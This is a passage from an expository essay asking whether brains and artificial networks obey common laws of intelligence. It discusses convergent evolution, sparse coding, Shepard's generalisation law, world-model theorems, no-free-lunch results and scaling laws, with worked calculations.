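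By this standard, birds and mammals mainly support a claim about vertebrates. They started with the same pallium and many of the same cell types, and a different early vertebrate might have led to neither kind of brain. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches makes a similar distinction in Quanta Magazine, saying there are few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates". Motion detection in flies and mammals would support a broader claim if researchers could show that it evolved twice. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), Powell argues that brains that build a picture of an animal's surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses). He therefore expects minds of some kind to evolve repeatedly, but does not extend this to human technology and culture, which appeared only once.

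### What a few cases can show

Even perfect agreement among a few independent cases leaves room for many exceptions. Suppose that a share q of all possible intelligent systems lacks some trait. If researchers draw n systems at random, the chance that all of them have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

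| Independent cases, all with the trait | Share of systems that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

With three cases, for example, 63% of systems could lack the trait, because the chance of all three having it would still be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.05. These figures are upper limits, so the true share might be zero. But no number of successes brings the limit to zero, so a strict law needs some further argument.

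The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the systems the claim covers, but they are not. Nobody can list all possible intelligent systems or draw from them at random. Every animal comes from one planet and one origin of life, and all those discussed here compute with neurons. Researchers choose species that are convenient to study, and they are more likely to write about a pair of species if its circuits look alike. If someone selects three cases because they match, the chance of three matches is 100% whatever the value of q, so the matches provide no evidence about q. Related species are also not independent cases. Thirty songbird species that inherited a circuit from one ancestor count as a single case, so the limit is 95% rather than 10%.

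### Do artificial networks count as further cases?

Artificial networks have no genes, so they cannot share Pax6 or a pallium with any animal. If a trait came from neither their designers nor their training data, they could be more independent of mammals than birds are. For other traits, they may add no independent evidence. Designers took the idea of simple connected units from neurons, and language models learned from human writing, often the same writing. Suppose that three animal lineages had a global workspace and that every language model had one too. If the demands of their task had produced it in the models, they might together count as a fourth case, and the limit would fall from 63% to 53%. If the models had learned it from human text, the limit would stay at 63%, no matter how many models were examined.

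Heading circuits are a more promising example, since a network can learn to track direction without any human text. In 2020 Christopher Cueva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track direction from the speed of each turn. The networks developed units that resembled the fly's compass neurons, and others that shifted the activity of those units when the simulated head turned. This is some evidence that the task favours this arrangement. But the researchers already knew the fly's circuit, and they required the networks to report direction as a sine and a cosine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The dispute over grid cells showed how much the choice of output can matter, so this result should not count as a fully independent case until networks with many other outputs also produce it.

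Artificial networks are more useful for finding exceptions to proposed laws. Showing how common a trait is requires a representative sample, but one exception refutes a strict law, no matter how researchers found it or who designed it. For example, the networks that tracked position without grid cells did not have to be a random sample of possible minds to count as exceptions.

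## Laws derived from constraints

A few independent cases of convergence cannot establish a strict law, but a proof might. Researchers seeking such a proof describe a task and its constraints, work out what any system performing the task under those constraints must do, and only then look at brains and networks. Marr's argument about the cash register had this form. Resemblances are then needed only to check that the assumptions hold for the systems in question, not to establish the law.

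### Edge detectors

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to edges and bars. Each of these "simple cells" responds to details of a certain size and orientation in one small part of the visual field. Units in the first layer of networks trained on photographs respond to similar features. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that, for a code learned from natural images, it is enough to require that the code preserve the information in each image and be sparse, meaning that only a few units are active for any one image, to produce units with these responses.

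They described a patch of an image, I, as a sum of basic patterns φ₁, φ₂, … in amounts a₁, a₂, …, and looked for the patterns and amounts that minimise

E = Σ(I − a₁φ₁ − a₂φ₂ − …)² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …].

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how badly the code reproduces the patch. The second part penalises activity, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. One penalty they used was S(x) = log(1 + x²). Suppose two units could represent a patch equally well with activities (2, 0) or (1.41, 1.41), which have the same total squared activity. With σ = 1, the penalty is log 5 ≈ 1.61 for the first code and 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 for the second, so leaving one unit silent gives the lower penalty.

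The program alternated between finding the best amounts for each patch and slightly adjusting the patterns to reduce E. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were small, oriented and selective for scale. They matched simple cells well but not exactly. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a range of scales of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5.

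Principal components analysis, an older method, finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much variance as possible. On the same images, most of these patterns spread over the whole patch and resemble no known cell. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not capture edges. It produces patterns that look the same even when the researchers scramble the edges in the images but keep those correlations.

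The edge detectors depend on the natural scenes as well as the sparse objective. When Olshausen and Field instead trained the program on artificial images made of a few bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and it learned gratings (stripes across the whole patch) when the images were made of a few gratings.

This can explain how a cortex and an artificial network develop similar filters without either copying the other, since both learn from scenes full of edges. But Olshausen and Field showed only that sparseness is sufficient to produce such filters. An image classifier learns to name objects, usually without any penalty like S, so it may develop edge detectors because edges help with that task. Designers of convolutional networks also make each filter small, so the network still has to learn the filters' orientation but not their small size.

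The theory also leaves much of vision unexplained. Olshausen and Field gave as examples the preference of some simple cells for one direction of movement and the complex responses of cells at later stages. They suggested that a network could carry out their procedure using only local connections, but later modellers doubted that the cortex could do this, because each synapse would need information about many distant cells. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considers what sparse coding would imply for the brain, particularly when there are more patterns than independent dimensions in an image.

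### Shepard's law of generalisation

A bird that falls ill after eating one butterfly has to decide which other butterflies to avoid. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of treating a new stimulus like an old one falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where k sets how steeply it falls. The table gives the values for k = 1, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve for comparison.

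| Distance | Exponential, e^(−d) | Gaussian, e^(−d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Researchers arrange the stimuli in a "psychological space" so that those that people or animals confuse more often lie closer together, and the law uses distance in this space rather than a physical difference, such as one in wavelength. This arrangement does not guarantee that the law holds, because the stimuli also have to fit on a line or in a space with few dimensions. Suppose three tones, A, B and C, lie at equal intervals on a line, and the probability of generalising is 0.6 both from A to B and from B to C. The exponential law then predicts 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from A to C, whereas a Gaussian curve predicts 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, so researchers can test the two against each other in an experiment.

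Shepard derived the curve from an assumption about the world, that objects belong to natural kinds whose members share important properties, such as being poisonous. Each kind occupies a region of psychological space. After one bad butterfly, the bird knows that the poisonous region includes that point, but not how large the region is or where it lies. In one dimension, a region of length s can cover the first point in a range of positions of length s. It covers a second point at distance d as well in a range of length s − d, or not at all if s is less than d. If p(s) is the probability density of the different sizes, then

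g(d) = ∫p(s)(s − d)ds / ∫p(s)s ds,

where the upper integral runs over sizes greater than d and the lower one over all sizes. With p(s) = ke^(−ks), the upper integral is e^(−kd)/k and the lower one is 1/k, so the answer is exactly e^(−kd).

In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan justify this choice of p(s) as the one with maximum entropy, roughly meaning that it assumes the least about the sizes. They add that any other reasonable choice gives an approximately exponential curve. For example, if every size up to 2 is equally likely, g(d) = (1 − d/2)², which is 0.25 at a distance of 1 and zero at 2. Whatever the sizes, the formula's curve falls fastest at the start, so it can't have the rounded top of a Gaussian.

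They also trained a small network whose hidden units stood for regions of different sizes, and its responses fell off exponentially. This illustrates the derivation but is not independent evidence for the law, because they had made the connections to larger regions exponentially weaker. When they taught the network that a neighbouring stimulus lacked the consequence, its response dropped sharply there, as the theory predicts. The exponential curve applies only when a learner has seen a single example. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* makes the same point and restates the theory in more general Bayesian terms.

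The law has fitted data from several senses and species, but most of the earlier experiments used small sets of simple stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the law also holds for complex natural stimuli, based on 214,200 similarity judgements and 390,819 generalisation judgements. The study tested a broader version of the law, which requires a curve of the same general shape but not an exact exponential. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) say the law is meant to apply to intelligent entities anywhere in the universe, but all this evidence comes from animals on Earth.

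Some data do not fit the law. Nosofsky (1988) reported that experiments on identifying and categorising stimuli gave a Gaussian curve, and Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, wrote that experimental curves are often Gaussian. These results contradict the derivation, which rules out a rounded top. Noisy perception could explain the conflict. If a learner is unsure exactly where a stimulus lies, averaging an exponential curve over the possible positions rounds off its peak. This is plausible for stimuli that are hard to tell apart, but unless researchers measure the noise separately, they could explain away any rounded curve. Staddon and Reid proposed instead that a simple diffusion process produces both exponential and Gaussian curves.

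Another objection is that similarity is not always symmetric, whereas distance is. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in 1977 that people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea.

### A second derivation of the same curve

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derives the law without natural kinds. He treats perception as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, so it sometimes turns a stimulus x into a different percept y. Each such error has a cost L(x, y), and an efficient channel makes the average cost as low as its capacity allows. By a standard result in information theory, the best channel has the form

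P(y | x) = q(y)e^(sL(x, y)) / Z(x),

where q(y) is how often y occurs as a percept overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and s is a negative number whose size depends on the capacity. Shepard measured generalisation by

G = √[P(y | x)P(x | y) / (P(x | x)P(y | y))].

Substituting the first formula into the second cancels q and Z. If L is zero for correct perception and L(x, y) = L(y, x), then G = e^(sL(x, y)).

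Generalisation therefore falls exponentially as the loss from an error increases. This gives Shepard's law if the loss is proportional to distance, but a Gaussian curve over distance if the loss is proportional to distance squared. Sims's version can accommodate Nosofsky's results, but it predicts the curve's shape only if one already knows the losses.

Sims estimated the costs for nine published experiments, in which people identified colours, tastes, line lengths, vibrations on the skin and other stimuli. The fit was almost perfect. However, he estimated the costs from the same confusions that he then compared with the curve, and if the costs can take any values, some set of them will reproduce any table of confusions without zeros. Sims puts more weight on three predictions that distinguish his theory from its rivals:

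- **Capacity:** Noise that reduces how much information people receive should make the curve shallower by a calculable amount. In an experiment on spoken consonants at six noise levels, the slopes closely followed the predictions.
- **Unequal costs:** When experimenters charged people more for overestimating loudness than for underestimating it, the inferred costs became asymmetric. They were symmetric when the charges were equal. This offers an answer to objections like Tversky's, though only for asymmetries that come from costs.
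- **Artificial systems:** The JPEG format for compressing images discards fine detail, so some pixels come out with the wrong value. Its "confusions" between pixel values also followed an exponential curve, with costs that Sims took from the algorithm instead of estimating them.

JPEG is useful independent evidence because its designers were not trying to reproduce Shepard's curve. But JPEG is not intelligent, so Sims's law is about efficient communication in general. The law also describes only which stimuli a system confuses, not how it represents them. Other theorists have derived similar curves from the length of computer programs and from symmetries of measurement, so observing the curve does not show which derivation is right. *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-offs* (2026) describes the broader view behind Sims's approach, that errors help show how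 a system trades off information and accuracy.

### Agents that must model their environment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can act intelligently without learning an explicit representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot be entirely right for an agent that is general enough. They assume the following:

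- The environment has a finite number of states. The next state, s′, depends only on the current state, s, and the agent's action, a, with fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a).
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and its choices are not random.
- The agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and either-or combinations of these.
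- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They conclude that anyone who can observe the agent's choices under different goals can calculate an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.22 for n = 11, 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer sequences of subgoals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment.

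A robot and a sticky door illustrate the proof. Suppose each push has a 0.3 chance of opening the door, and the robot has two buttons. Its goal is either to press the left button and then see the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or to press the right button and then see it open more than r times. The robot must choose a button before it starts pushing, so its best choice depends only on which outcome is more likely.

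| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An observer who sees the robot switch buttons at r = 3 can infer that the door opens on about 26% to 35% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range. A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the test for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole table of probabilities.

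The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the very next step. Such an agent does not need a model, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each is to succeed. Even an agent that the theorem covers may know little about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, five times the probability.

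No real agent is likely to meet the last assumption, which requires doing fairly well at every goal of a given length. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover accurate probabilities if the agents did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot always see which state they are in, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. But the extension to hidden states relies on goals that refer to the true states, even if the agent cannot observe them. Because the goals have no time limit, an agent can do as well as possible after its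 first choice by moving at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. An agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe would not need to know the underlying world.

The theorem leaves the form of the model almost entirely open. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for the table of probabilities, and prove only that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct that table. They say that the agent need not use a model for planning. An enormous list of the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as a compact map in a hidden layer. The theorem therefore supports a law about the information general agents have, but gives no reason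 to expect two such agents to represent it the same way.

Even so, this result goes further than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that the best controller does not act at random, which would also be true of a controller that always did the same thing.

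### Why such laws need assumptions about the environment

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved several *no-free-lunch theorems*. One of them implies that no learning method is better than any other on new cases when results are averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. For example, suppose a forager has tried some berries and has to guess which of two new kinds are edible. In the four possible worlds, the edible kinds are both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever the forager guesses, it gets both right in one world, one right in two worlds, and none right in the other. The average is one out of two, which is no better than tossing a coin.

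A learner can do better than chance only if some worlds are more likely than others and its method suits the likely ones. No mechanism is therefore the best way to learn in every conceivable environment, so a law that links a mechanism to successful learning has to specify the environments it covers. This does not rule out laws of intelligence, because our world clearly has patterns, while most of the worlds in Wolpert's average have none.

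Each of the results above depends on such an assumption, and one can describe a world in which it fails:

| Result | Assumption about the environment | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detectors | Images contain many small, oriented parts | The same program learns pixels or gratings |
| Shepard's law | Things with the same consequence lie in one region | If poisonous butterflies are scattered at random, similarity is no guide |
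| World models | The probabilities stay the same | If they change unpredictably every day, past experience is no guide |

Stating the assumption also makes the law easier to test. If animals that had only ever seen gratings still developed edge detectors, sparse coding could not be the whole explanation.

### Sparse compositionality and genericity

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Tomaso Poggio and John Gabrieli (2026) suggest two much broader principles that could apply to both brains and machines. They compare AI today to electricity between Volta's battery and Maxwell's theory, because engineers can build useful systems but nobody has a theory of why they work.

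The first is *sparse compositionality*. They argue that the functions worth learning, such as the one that takes an image to the name of an object, consist of steps with only a few inputs each. Suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible values. A complete table of its outputs has 100 million (10⁸) entries. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only seven steps. If the intermediate results also have ten possible values, each step has a table of 100 entries, for a total of 700. A learner that assumes this structure has far less to learn, and a deep network can represent the structure naturally if its layers are arranged to match.

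Poggio and Gabrieli say that this structure follows from efficient computability. Any function that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time breaks down into a manageable number of small steps, much as a program breaks down into elementary operations. The mathematical part is sound, but it gives only limited support for a law about representations, because the same function usually has many such breakdowns. Two deep networks can therefore both have the structure and still compute differently.

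Efficient computability also doesn't guarantee that a function can be learned. Good encryption methods are easy to compute, but their designers intend the key to be practically impossible to work out from examples of the output. A learner may therefore fail to find the right steps even when they exist. Poggio and Gabrieli's second principle addresses this problem.

They call it *genericity*. Learning by small adjustments works only if small changes give some indication of which direction is better. The function x₁x₂ gives none at the point where both inputs are zero, because changing either input alone leaves the product at zero. But if one shifts both inputs by 1, the function becomes

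(x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) = x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1,

and each input now has an effect of its own. Poggio and Gabrieli conjecture that the functions we care about do not depend on a special choice of zero point and usually contain simple terms like these. This would help to explain why training rarely gets stuck, as would the scarcity of bad valleys that Ganguli describes. They acknowledge that it is less well established than the first principle. To test it, researchers would need a measure of genericity that they could apply to a task before seeing whether networks learn it.

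Poggio and Gabrieli also assume that natural and artificial intelligence "cannot be unrelated" and so probably share principles. That is a reasonable hope for a research programme, but it does not establish a law. Even if both principles are correct, they mainly explain why learning is possible, and a brain and a network could satisfy them with quite different internal organisation.

### Compression in changing environments

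Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, offer a more direct explanation of why brains and deep networks should converge. They argue that anything that survives by predicting its surroundings with limited resources must compress its experience. When the surroundings keep changing, the most efficient compression relies on features that predict equally well everywhere.

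The main example has two features. One always matches the answer. The other, a shortcut, matches the answer in one context and is the opposite of the answer in the other, and the learner cannot tell which context it is in. If the two contexts are equally common, the shortcut is no better than guessing, so a learner that uses it wastes one bit of information per observation. A learner that uses the reliable feature needs extra bits only to work out the rule, and the number of these bits grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations.

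A learner could also keep the shortcut and store a correction for each context. Suppose a reliable representation takes 100 bits and each correction takes 5. With more than 20 contexts, the corrections take more bits than the reliable representation. Dittrich and Kinne predict such a crossover in both brains and networks, and call the growing storage needed for corrections an "exception tax". This may explain why image classifiers often rely on texture, if their training photographs vary too little to require many corrections.

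The argument about shortcuts is convincing, but it does not by itself establish convergence. Dittrich and Kinne count a representation as invariant if its relationship to the answer stays the same across environments, even if its values change, and many different representations could meet this condition. They also say that reliable features need not correspond to causes, since a camera might leave the same telltale mark on every picture. Their argument leads to representations of causes only if the environment consists of fairly independent mechanisms and changes in ways that affect them separately. They call this an empirical premise, which is the kind of assumption the no-free-lunch theorems require.

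A simpler explanation is that brains and networks converge because they receive similar images, perform similar tasks and have similar architectures. Dittrich and Kinne propose a good test of their theory. Researchers would keep the data and architecture fixed, vary the kinds of change a network experiences in training, and check whether exposure to an animal's natural range of changes makes the network more like that animal's brain. If accuracy on the ordinary task explained the resemblance just as well, their theory would not help explain it. They also say that their core claim fails if more efficient compression is not associated with better performance under controlled changes.

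They treat the existing evidence less carefully. They cite the convergence of brains and networks as support for their principle, but much of that convergence consists of brain scores, which very different networks can share. They also interpret differences, such as sparse firing in brains and dense activity in networks, as separate positions on the same trade-off. Unless the theory predicts those differences in advance, it is compatible with any result.

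### Derived laws and fitted curves

The scaling laws of machine learning are also equations with a few constants, but they are fitted to data, whereas these results are derived from constraints. Suppose researchers train networks of several sizes and find that the error halves, from 0.40 to 0.20, when the size increases a hundredfold. The formula error ∝ N⁻ᵃ fits with a ≈ 0.15, and it predicts an error of 0.10 after another hundredfold increase. The fit does not explain why the exponent is 0.15 or under what conditions the trend will continue. If better training data gave a different exponent, that would not contradict any theorem.

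The error limit that Richens and colleagues proved shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is also a power law. But that exponent follows from their assumptions. If an agent's choices violated the limit, the agent or its environment would fail to meet an assumption, or the proof would contain a mistake.

A fitted curve can later become a derived law. Shepard found his exponential in data before he derived it, and physicists measured exponents near critical points before they could explain them with renormalisation. Somebody may likewise derive the scaling exponents of neural networks from the structure of their training data. Even then, a scaling law would only relate a network's performance to its resources, and networks on the same curve could still have different representations.
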